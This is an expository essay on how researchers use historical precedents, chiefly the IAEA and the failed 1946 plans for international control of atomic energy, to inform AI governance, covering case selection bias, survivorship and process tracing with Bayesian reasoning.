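# Historical case studies of global risk governance: how they are done, and which precedents merit deeper study

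## What a historical precedent can be used for

Historical case studies of global risk governance examine how people dealt with earlier global dangers, such as nuclear weapons and the depletion of the ozone layer. Governance here includes the laws, treaties and other agreements, institutions, and informal restraints through which states, scientists and firms try to limit a danger. Over roughly the past decade, a small number of researchers have written such studies with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Advanced AI has little history to learn from, so they study technologies that have more.

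The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons, comes up more often than most precedents. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three founders of the AI company OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They described an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment for any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. They hoped that tracking computing and energy use would make this workable.

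People still propose nuclear governance as a model for AI. In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he saw three possible routes for AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He reportedly prefers an IAEA-style body. The other two routes are a merger of laboratories modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and the dominance of a single firm, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). A month earlier, a candidate for UN secretary-general had also made the nuclear comparison, as Digital Journal reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how capable their systems become. They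 did not say who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An inspectorate is the obvious candidate, which raises the question of what would have to be true for the IAEA's history to support creating one for AI.

### From the record to the cause, and from the cause to AI

A precedent is a past episode that someone cites as a guide to a present decision. An analogy is a claim that two situations share the features that matter for the conclusion drawn. Uranium and AI models differ in many ways, but a difference counts against an analogy between them only if the conclusion depends on it. A case study is a close investigation of one bounded historical episode, done to learn about a wider class of episodes.

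A mechanism is the chain of steps by which a cause produced an outcome. For the IAEA, the mechanism might be that inspectors measure a state's nuclear material, a diversion would show up in the accounts, and the government does not try because it expects to be exposed and punished. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different, for instance that more states would have built the bomb without inspectors. Any claim that the agency made a difference implies a counterfactual like this, which nobody can test directly.

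In its simplest form, the argument for an AI agency is that the world created the IAEA in 1957, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and so a similar agency would help control AI. This requires two inferences, one from the surviving record to what caused the outcome, and another from that cause to AI.

The IAEA's inspection record is mixed. Its head, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that apart from one inspection in June, his staff had carried out no on-site verification in Iran for more than six months (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). North Korea's programme is growing without any IAEA oversight. According to The New Indian Express' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*, the agency needed nearly two decades to make significant progress on its open questions in Syria, and Grossi has now reported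 that the Assad government was building a reactor configured to make material that could be used in weapons. These cases suggest that inspectors depend heavily on governments letting them in. They do not show that inspection achieved nothing, because its successes would be governments that considered building a bomb and decided against it, and a decision not to act leaves much less evidence for historians.

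An institution's apparent success may also have another cause. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, of the research organisation RAND, about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which IAEA inspections help to enforce. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from spreading. If that shared interest was the main cause of the treaty's success, the IAEA was a means of pursuing it, and a similar agency without such an interest behind it would probably achieve little.

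Even if inspection did restrain governments, it did so by accounting for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, physical and radioactive. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues (2024), who favour controls on computing hardware, accept that chips are harder to detect and that releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) creates a risk of spread with no direct nuclear parallel. Great-power backing is also in doubt. At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, France asked for an international framework and China for stronger regulation, but the United States opposed a global regulatory body (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

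Either inference can fail on its own. The precedent gives no support to the proposal if counting uranium never restrained any government, even if chips are as easy to count, or if AI offers nothing to count, even if counting uranium restrained a dozen governments. An agency for AI could still be a good idea for reasons unrelated to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How the practice grew

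Katja Grace's 2015 case studies are an early example of history written for this purpose. One of them follows the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret before anyone had built an atomic bomb. In July 2020 Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, posted a list of history topics he thought worth investigating, and in June 2021 he published a collection of the movement's case studies. Both appear under the Effective Altruism Forum's *History* tag, with well over a hundred other posts that vary widely in depth.

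Longer work followed. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a 2021 report by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on early plans for international control of atomic energy, and a 2022 report by Toby Ord on the development of the atomic bomb. From 2024 RAND published a series of works, some comparing several technologies. The research organisation Forethought published studies of the satellite consortium Intelsat in March 2025 and of the UN Charter in February 2026.

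The episodes that researchers study have changed as the technology has developed. Early studies focused on the 1940s, when the bomb was still a prospect or had just been built, while Hatz finds that more recent work turns to the IAEA, the non-proliferation treaty and arms control. She worries that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can finish a study of it. Some readers are sceptical of historical case studies in general. *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, a popular Forum post from April 2025, discusses a related kind of case study.

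### What 43 works took from the nuclear age

Hatz, of Uppsala University, mapped how researchers use nuclear history when they write about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles, preprints and reports in English, pairing "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". She used titles, abstracts and introductions to select works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works after excluding those that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, those that made no recommendation for AI, and those that only proposed applying existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

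These rules suit the summary of lessons she wanted, but they bias the sample towards people who found the nuclear case instructive. The second exclusion would remove a historian who spent years on the 1940s and concluded that the period supports no recommendations about AI. The review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but rather weak evidence of whether they are right to use it.

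She sorted the works into four problem areas, beginning with the early development and governance of a transformative technology. The main dispute here concerns secrecy, on which writers who studied much the same decade give different advice. Grace judged the success of Szilárd's secrecy efforts limited or ambiguous at best, though she thought they probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could do. Ord stresses that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm because it damages deliberation and trust.

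Most authors writing on international security avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and an arms race is about weapons. Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a model that combines the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. In this model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted the doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could attack the infrastructure that the bid depends on. O'Keefe (2024) based "Chips for Peace" on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Under this proposal, states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and together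 restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

The IAEA belongs to Hatz's area of international institutions and agreements, where most authors support copying it for AI only with reservations. They cite its trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the speed of AI development and the large role of private firms. Many would combine pieces of several institutions instead. Baker (2023) is more hopeful about verification. He thinks the problem could be reduced to a scale that nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Hickey (2024) draws a narrower lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, that permitted and forbidden systems should be easy to tell apart.

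The last area is domestic safety regulation. Papers in this area borrow two requirements from the rules for nuclear power stations. A developer must show that certain risks stay below a preset threshold, and must report accidents and near-accidents. Trout (2024) looks at nuclear liability law, which typically directs claims to the operator, caps them and requires insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, perhaps because a national regulator does not need a rival's consent.

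### How much similarity each use needs

Hatz argues that copying an institution is only one use of a precedent. A precedent can also supply concepts for thinking about strategy, warn of what will not work, and widen the range of options that people are prepared to discuss. In her view, these uses benefit from some common ground but do not require close similarity, and differences may even make a warning stronger. This is her reply to critics of the nuclear analogy, who usually object that AI is too different from the bomb.

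She is right that overall resemblance is the wrong test, but her claim needs more qualification when a precedent is used as a warning. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they warn that AI proposals which freeze one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. They may well be right, but the warning depends on the first inference, about why the Soviet Union refused, and the cause is open to dispute. Zaidi and Dafoe also list growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. If Stalin would have refused any plan, the episode is no evidence about fairness. The warning also depends on the second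 inference, that the same resentment operates between today's AI powers.

Hatz's better example is a policy that worked for nuclear material but would not work for AI, because there the lesson does come from the difference between the domains. But the claim that an IAEA for AI would fail because software cannot be weighed and counted assumes that weighing and counting made the IAEA effective, and that an AI agency would depend on them too. If the superpowers' common interest mattered more, the intangibility of software is a smaller problem and the American position at the Security Council a larger one. Even where AI lacks something the IAEA relied on, a substitute might exist, as Baker argues for chips. A warning that a policy would fail therefore assumes a shared cause just as an endorsement does, although it can still be right if the domains differ in any number of other ways.

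How closely a precedent must resemble the present case depends on how a writer uses the concept borrowed from it. Asking whether AI competition is an arms race requires no similarity, because the comparison is useful even if the answer is mostly no. The nuclear arms race suggested some parts of Stafford and colleagues' model, but their result depends on the model's assumptions. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is harmless as a label for a possible situation, but Hendrycks and colleagues also propose it as a way to deter a bid for dominance. This deterrence works only if rivals can detect the bid in time and sabotage it effectively, and the nuclear record cannot establish either.

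Hatz's claim holds best when a precedent is used to widen the options. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government study, proposed international control of atomic energy on a scale that would normally sound absurd, and Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) have revived its central idea for emerging technologies. The historical record is enough to show that serious people once considered such a plan, regardless of why it failed or whether AI resembles plutonium. The precedent therefore answers only the objection that no government would ever discuss such an arrangement, not the objection that it would not work.

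Hatz also makes a stronger, causal claim, that transformative technologies can open brief windows in which ambitious proposals become politically viable. This generalisation rests heavily on one window, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute to the spectacular impact of the bomb and the sense of international crisis around it. Several writers in her sample observe that nothing comparable to Hiroshima has united opinion about AI. If it took a shock of that kind to open the window, the precedent supports her claim for AI only if a similar shock occurs.

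The options people consider also depend on which history they read. Someone who reads only about nuclear weapons will propose inspectorates, treaties and international monopolies. The European Union's AI Act, which draws on product safety law, uses risk management instead.

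## How researchers choose which episodes to study

Case selection is the rule, stated or not, by which a researcher chooses which episodes to study. Researchers who look to history for guidance on AI governance mostly use four rules: they pick episodes that are famous, that resemble AI, that have sources they can read, or that ended differently from one another.

### Four rules and what they support

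In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. For example, Altman had suggested a body like the IAEA, and others had called for a moratorium on some AI research, similar to earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments.

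Fame is a good reason to study an episode if the aim is to check an argument that politicians are already hearing. But famous episodes are a poor guide to what usually happens when a new danger appears, because people tend to remember episodes for how they ended. A technology that worried experts for a few years and then dropped out of the news, without a treaty or a disaster, is unlikely to become a popular analogy. Vermeer discusses failures, but he defines a governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing controls, so a danger that nobody tried to control would not count.

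Studying episodes that resemble AI helps researchers apply a past cause to AI now. It doesn't help them establish what that cause was, since historians can be just as unsure about what happened with a technology very like AI. Choosing by resemblance also requires researchers to decide in advance which features matter. Someone who thinks of AI as software will study encryption, while someone who thinks of it as a weapon will study the atomic bomb. Vermeer tabulates the features he considers relevant, so readers can at least dispute his choices.

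Researchers also choose cases for convenience. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) observe that scholars choose cases based on time, money, expertise and access. They consider these reasons legitimate but not methodological, and advise anyone who chooses this way to work out afterwards how the chosen cases compare with the rest. Gisselquist writes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars quite commonly admit choosing their cases for practical reasons and constructing the comparison later.

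English-speaking researchers often rely on English-language sources because they are convenient. These can show what American and British officials thought, but they are much weaker on why Moscow or Beijing refused. The supply of sources also depends on how an episode ended. A successful treaty leaves behind a secretariat, meeting reports and official histories, whereas a proposal dropped inside a ministry may leave only a few memos. Researchers who choose well-documented episodes may therefore unintentionally study mostly successes.

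Choosing for variation in outcome means selecting some episodes that produced an agreement and some that did not. A researcher can then check whether a supposed cause of success was also present in the failures. This comparison alone does not identify the cause, because successes and failures usually differ in many ways. A study of one success and one failure also does not show how common either is.

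### Selection on the outcome

Researchers who study only successes can mistake a common event for a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments could have agreed a treaty against some global danger in 40 episodes and did so in 10. A warning event, such as an accident or an alarming discovery, came before 9 of the 10 successes and 27 of the 30 failures. Looking only at the successes would suggest that warnings produce treaties, although treaties were no more likely after a warning than without one.

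| | Treaty | No treaty | Share with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning event | 9 | 27 | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| No warning event | 1 | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Governments agreed a treaty in 25% of the episodes with a warning and 25% of those without one. If warnings had come before only 3 of the failures, the treaty rate would have been 75% with a warning and about 4% without. The 10 successes are the same in both versions, so a researcher who studied only them could not find out which version is true, however closely they looked. They could learn that a warning is not strictly necessary, because one treaty came without it. Even with all 40 episodes, much remains uncertain, because the rate without a warning is based on four cases and one more treaty among them would double it.

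Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, meaning the outcome a study tries to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, found it in some of the best-regarded work in her field. Many scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, and the scholars concluded that this contributed to growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the relationship was slightly negative. The pattern disappeared once the slow-growing countries were included, though Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, because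 a test with one cause and no control variables cannot do that.

Her data also show how a rule for choosing cases can select on the outcome even when the outcome isn't part of the rule. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. A specialist who chose those countries because they could read the languages, without considering growth rates, would still be choosing fast growers, since East Asia grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period and Africa by 1.0%. Relying on English-language archives could similarly mislead researchers who study treaties.

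Adding a few failures helps only with the parts of an argument that they test. The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to a sequence that began with foreign military pressure. She used contrasting cases such as Prussia and Japan to test later steps, but not the first. Geddes tested the first step on Latin American countries whose landowners and villages fitted Skocpol's description. She counted eight occasions on which a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only one was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Two other revolutions occurred without such a defeat beforehand. Geddes calls this test imperfect too, partly because she did not pick the countries at random.

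A study's end date can have the same effect. The economist Albert Hirschman ended his history of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the rate had fallen from 33% to around 10% in two years, and suggested that rival groups would learn that pushing prices up was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. Similarly, the claim that only nine states have nuclear weapons describes the situation today, and later events could change it.

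### Seven types of case

Choosing episodes at random would keep the researcher's preferences out of the selection, but small random samples are often unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases from a population whose average was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample averages were centered on 0.5, but many were far from it. Their standard deviation was 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of a thousand. Since a case study rarely covers more than five episodes, Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing deliberately, and they describe seven types of case. The examples below apply each type to the claim that warnings lead to treaties.

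| Type | What the researcher picks | Main use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | A case that fits a known pattern | Examining how the cause works | A warning followed by a treaty, if that is the usual sequence |
| Diverse | Two or more cases that cover the full range | Seeing the whole variety | A binding treaty, a voluntary code and a failed negotiation |
| Extreme | A case with a very unusual cause or outcome | Looking for possible causes or effects | A treaty that every state joined |
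| Deviant | A case that the accepted explanation fits badly | Finding a missing cause | A treaty that no warning preceded |
| Influential | A case on which the overall result depends heavily | Checking that result | The one treaty without a warning among the invented 40 |
| Most similar | Cases alike in background but not in the suspected cause | Isolating that cause | Two chemicals with similar makers and uses, only one of which had an accident |
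| Most different | Cases that share little except the suspected cause and the outcome | Ruling out other causes as necessary | A chemical and a weapon, each with a warning and a treaty |

In the invented numbers, the influential case is the one treaty without a warning. If closer reading showed that it was a failure, the treaty rate without a warning would fall from 25% to zero, so a historian could reasonably spend a year on that episode.

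Choosing an extreme case resembles the practice that Geddes criticises, but Seawright and Gerring argue that it is safe as long as the researcher keeps the ordinary cases in view and uses the extreme one only to find hypotheses. Treating the most successful treaty in history as representative of treaties in general would be a mistake. In simulations of comparative case studies, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that selection rules differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions.

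All seven types presuppose a population, because a case can be typical or deviant only relative to others. This is a problem for work on AI, where the population can be unclear. Vermeer also chose his four technologies because they differ from one another, which makes them closest to the diverse type. But they could represent every major technology since 1945, only the dangerous ones, or the ones that people in AI policy often mention, and how much weight his findings deserve depends on which group they represent.

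### Which failures to compare

A negative case is an episode in which the outcome of interest could have happened but did not. The "could have" condition comes from *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004), which advises researchers to exclude cases where the outcome was impossible. For example, researchers can learn little about why revolutions happen from the fact that the United States had no social revolution in 1900, because one was not a realistic possibility.

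The rule matters because including irrelevant failures can create a false pattern. If 60 medieval epidemics without warning events were added to the 40 invented episodes, none would have a treaty, since medieval rulers had no means of agreeing one worldwide. The treaty rate among episodes without a warning would fall from 25% to below 2%, so warnings would appear to make treaties much more likely.

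The rule of studying only cases where the outcome was possible is harder to apply when the supposed cause is also what makes the outcome possible. For example, governments cannot agree a treaty against a danger they have never heard of. A researcher who excludes unknown dangers for this reason also excludes the best evidence that warnings matter. The researcher can then ask only whether warnings help once governments know of the danger, a narrower question that is probably closer to the position of AI today.

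Researchers sometimes also have to answer the question under study before they can decide what was possible. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a negative case only if Stalin might have accepted some other plan, so a researcher who compares it with successful treaties should explain why she thinks he might have.

### What a success can still show

Studying a success on its own is still worthwhile. Geddes herself thinks such studies are ideal for working out in detail how something comes about and for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. If a minister opposed a treaty in March, read about an accident in April and argued for the treaty in May, citing the accident, that is evidence of how the warning worked in this episode, and it does not depend on what happened in other episodes. One well-documented success is also enough to refute the claim that rival states can never agree on a dangerous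 technology.

But the researcher still needs to examine the 27 failures. Ministers may have cited accidents just as earnestly in those cases, and if they did, citing an accident is weak evidence that it changed anything. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) that selection bias should concern qualitative researchers even if they do not want to generalise. A study of successes can therefore suggest a mechanism for AI policy to use, but researchers need the failures to estimate how often it works.

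### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Case selection has already shaped advice to a government. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, and asked for a report on AI policy. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), combines technical evidence with three main historical cases.

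Each case illustrates a lesson. The early internet shows how long design choices last. Its designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses remained as it grew. In 1988 a graduate student's program got into 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Tobacco illustrates the need for transparency, because manufacturers publicly stressed uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful while their own research confirmed that it was. The oil industry illustrates the need for independent checks. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy, while the company described such projections as speculative.

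Many case studies give no selection rule, but Bommasani and colleagues state theirs. They concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This helps a policymaker who wants to know when to act. But it leaves out moments when regulation would have achieved nothing or wasn't needed, so their conclusion that early opportunities for policy are valuable follows partly from how they chose the cases.

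They also say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives or incentives of tobacco and oil companies, and note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks. Some commenters on the draft went further and called AI companies more cooperative than the industries in the cases. The disclaimer is fair, but it weakens the argument. If tobacco companies hid their research because of incentives that AI companies lack, we can learn little about AI from their history. A weaker argument still holds, which is that companies know more about their products than outsiders do, and outsiders cannot easily tell an honest company from a dishonest one.

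The report lacks a detailed case of an industry that found evidence of harm in its own product and published it. Tobacco and oil companies both hid what they knew, and governments were slow to act on both. If governments acted sooner on open industries, the case for compulsory disclosure would be much stronger, but if they were just as slow, something else would have to explain the delay, such as lobbying or the product's popularity. The history of tobacco suggests that something else was involved, because outside researchers published strong evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, yet the first federal regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. Cases of honest industries would also show what independent audits cost when companies have hidden nothing.

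The report includes three short success stories, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. They are useful evidence that an industry can prosper under regulation. For instance, American carmakers resisted seat belts before a federal mandate in 1968, but the belts did not make cars unaffordable. However, none of the three stories compares companies that disclosed a danger with companies that hid one, so they cannot test the lesson about transparency.

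### Why the record contains no global catastrophe

No set of cases, however carefully chosen, can include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to study it. Researchers can study plagues and world wars only because some people lived through them.

If 1,000 worlds each went through a crisis with a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, about 900 would survive. If another 1,000 faced a 50% chance, about 500 would survive. Historians in every surviving world would find the same record of one crisis and no catastrophe, so they cannot infer from the absence of a catastrophe which group they are in. They can look for other evidence of how dangerous the crisis was, including near misses, but survival also affects which of that evidence they get to study.

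This limits what researchers can count as a success. Vermeer lists the absence of nuclear weapons from warfare since 1945 among the "unequivocal successes" of governance. Historians would have survived the use of a single bomb on a battlefield, so the fact that nobody has used one needs an explanation, whether or not governance is the right one. The absence of a nuclear war that ended civilisation is much weaker evidence, because any historians around to study the period would observe it, however likely such a war had been.

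## Finding causes within one episode

A researcher who wants to know why the atomic negotiations of 1946 failed has only one outcome to work with. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, accept that their case is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore advise against using the outcome as the main evidence, and instead examine the many moments within the episode when officials received information, formed beliefs and made plans.

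Evidence from each of these moments can count for or against an explanation. For example, if a spy scandal turned American officials against an agreement, their support should have weakened after the scandal, not before. Political scientists use the term "process tracing" for testing rival explanations of one episode against evidence about each step between cause and outcome.

### The American plans and the Soviet reply

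In July 1944, a year before the first atomic test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate shared control of atomic energy. American officials began detailed planning only after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN commission on the subject, and the State Department appointed a committee to write a proposal.

The result was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drafted largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report assumed that inspection alone would not be enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, carry out every dangerous activity itself, and license the rest. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left defenceless if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its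 bombs only at the end of a gradual process. The report also placed hope in "denaturing", which meant treating nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, but this turned out to be unworkable.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the UN, and Baruch rewrote it. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He left mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then abandoned the process with little loss to itself.

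The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The Americans would have had to disarm before they could be confident that nobody else was building a bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

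### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes four ways to test an explanation against evidence. They differ in how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and how likely if it were false. The examples below test the claim that Stalin would have refused any plan for international control.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example of passing |
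|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely | A Soviet newspaper attacks the American plan |
| Hoop | It survives, with little gain | It is almost ruled out | The Soviet bomb project continues during the talks |
| Smoking gun | It is strongly supported | It becomes slightly less likely | Stalin orders his diplomats to refuse whatever the Americans offer |
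| Doubly decisive | It is strongly supported and its rivals are almost ruled out | It is almost ruled out | Full, reliable minutes show Stalin deciding to refuse every possible plan |

If Stalin had shut the Soviet project down in the summer of 1946, the claim would be very hard to defend. The project continued, so the claim passes the hoop test. But a leader waiting for better terms would also have kept his scientists working until there was a treaty, as the Americans did.

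Failing to find a smoking gun matters much less, because Stalin could have decided to refuse everything without writing it down, or the order could still be in a closed archive. Historians rarely have evidence good enough for a doubly decisive test, so they base most conclusions on many pieces of weaker evidence.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. Its simplest form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

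odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a historian gives a probability of 0.4 to the claim that Stalin would have refused any plan. The odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67. She then finds a Soviet memo that she thinks is four times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. She multiplies the odds by four to get about 2.67, which is a probability of 2.67 ÷ 3.67, or about 0.73.

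The rule also shows why one result of a hoop or smoking-gun test can change a claim's probability much more than the other. If a true claim passes a hoop test 95% of the time and a false one passes 60% of the time, passing raises a starting probability of 0.4 only to 0.51, but failing cuts it to 0.08. If a smoking gun turns up 20% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false, finding it raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.87, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.35.

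A second memo as strong as the first would raise the historian's estimate from 0.73 to 0.91, but only if it were independent. If its author had copied the first memo, the historian would have learned nothing new and should stay at 0.73. It is similarly easy to mistake several books that repeat one diplomat's recollection for independent evidence.

The obvious objection is that the "four times" is a guess, because nobody can rerun the episode many times and count how often Stalin produced such a memo. A colleague who thinks the memo only twice as likely under the claim would end with a probability of 0.57 for the claim, and one who thinks it ten times as likely would end with 0.87. The arithmetic may therefore only make a prejudice look precise.

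Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), concede that researchers cannot specify these probabilities unambiguously, but argue that writing them down still helps to locate a disagreement and trains people to weigh evidence more consistently. Two historians who reach different conclusions can find out whether they started with different expectations or read the same memo differently. This is a good reason for specialists to use the method when they disagree, but it doesn't make a figure like 0.73 a measurement. For most case studies, the useful part is asking how likely the evidence would be if a rival explanation were true.

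### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure of international control was overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have led to an agreement. Their account covers Soviet interests, American terms, secrecy and American domestic politics, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

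Soviet interests explain the most. According to the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is less of a smoking gun than it looks, because it is a late recollection by a diplomat, and Stalin gave his diplomats little say in atomic matters. Gromyko also said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. On this account, Stalin may have refused partly because he expected the Americans to keep their weapons, which is a weaker claim than that he would have refused any deal.

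If Baruch's terms were the problem, the Soviets should have reacted better to the milder plan that came before his, and there is some sign that they did. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an article published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. This is weak evidence, because showing interest didn't commit them to anything, and Truman never offered them the earlier plan as a treaty.

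Other evidence suggests that the milder plan would have met the same objections. In its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan, *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the Americans could continue making bombs during most of the process. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had not specified when they would stop either. In 1946 the physicist D. V. Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, remarked that any international authority would in reality probably be American, an objection that would also have applied to Oppenheimer's milder version.

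The veto, which Baruch made the centre of his case, probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, including by war, whatever the voting rules. Washington would also have rejected Gromyko's plan even without its veto clause, because it required early American disarmament.

Secrecy and domestic politics could have caused the failure mainly by making the American terms worse or the Soviets more suspicious. There is good evidence that they affected the terms. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in four. Secrecy rules stifled their disagreement with Groves, and Truman took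 his view from Groves, so he had less reason to give up the American monopoly in negotiations.

Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch changed the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. This convincingly explains how the American offer became harsher. But it explains the plan's failure only if Stalin would have accepted a better offer, and most of the evidence about him suggests he would not have.

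The American side might also have blocked an agreement on its own. By mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of reaching one and was negotiating for propaganda. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a substantial compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. So even a surprising Soviet concession in the autumn of 1946 might not have led to an agreement.

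These two refusals support the case for overdetermination, but less strongly than if they had been fully independent. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the causes were interrelated. If Stalin refused because he expected Truman to keep the bomb, and American officials lost interest because they expected Stalin to cheat, then distrust contributed to both refusals, and reducing it early enough might have changed both. Zaidi and Dafoe's judgement is therefore well supported for the second half of 1946, when both governments had largely given up, but less so for 1944 and 1945.

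This judgement is also less secure because it depends most heavily on what Moscow would have accepted, and the sources on the Soviet side are limited. Zaidi and Dafoe say that they concentrated on the United States because there is relatively little historical work on the Soviet Union, and that this restricted their analysis. They do draw on historians of the Soviet side, such as David Holloway and Vladislav Zubok, and note that new material appears regularly, citing as an example the Holloway article that Gromyko's remark comes from. But a record of how Stalin decided to answer Baruch would be more useful than more American memoirs.

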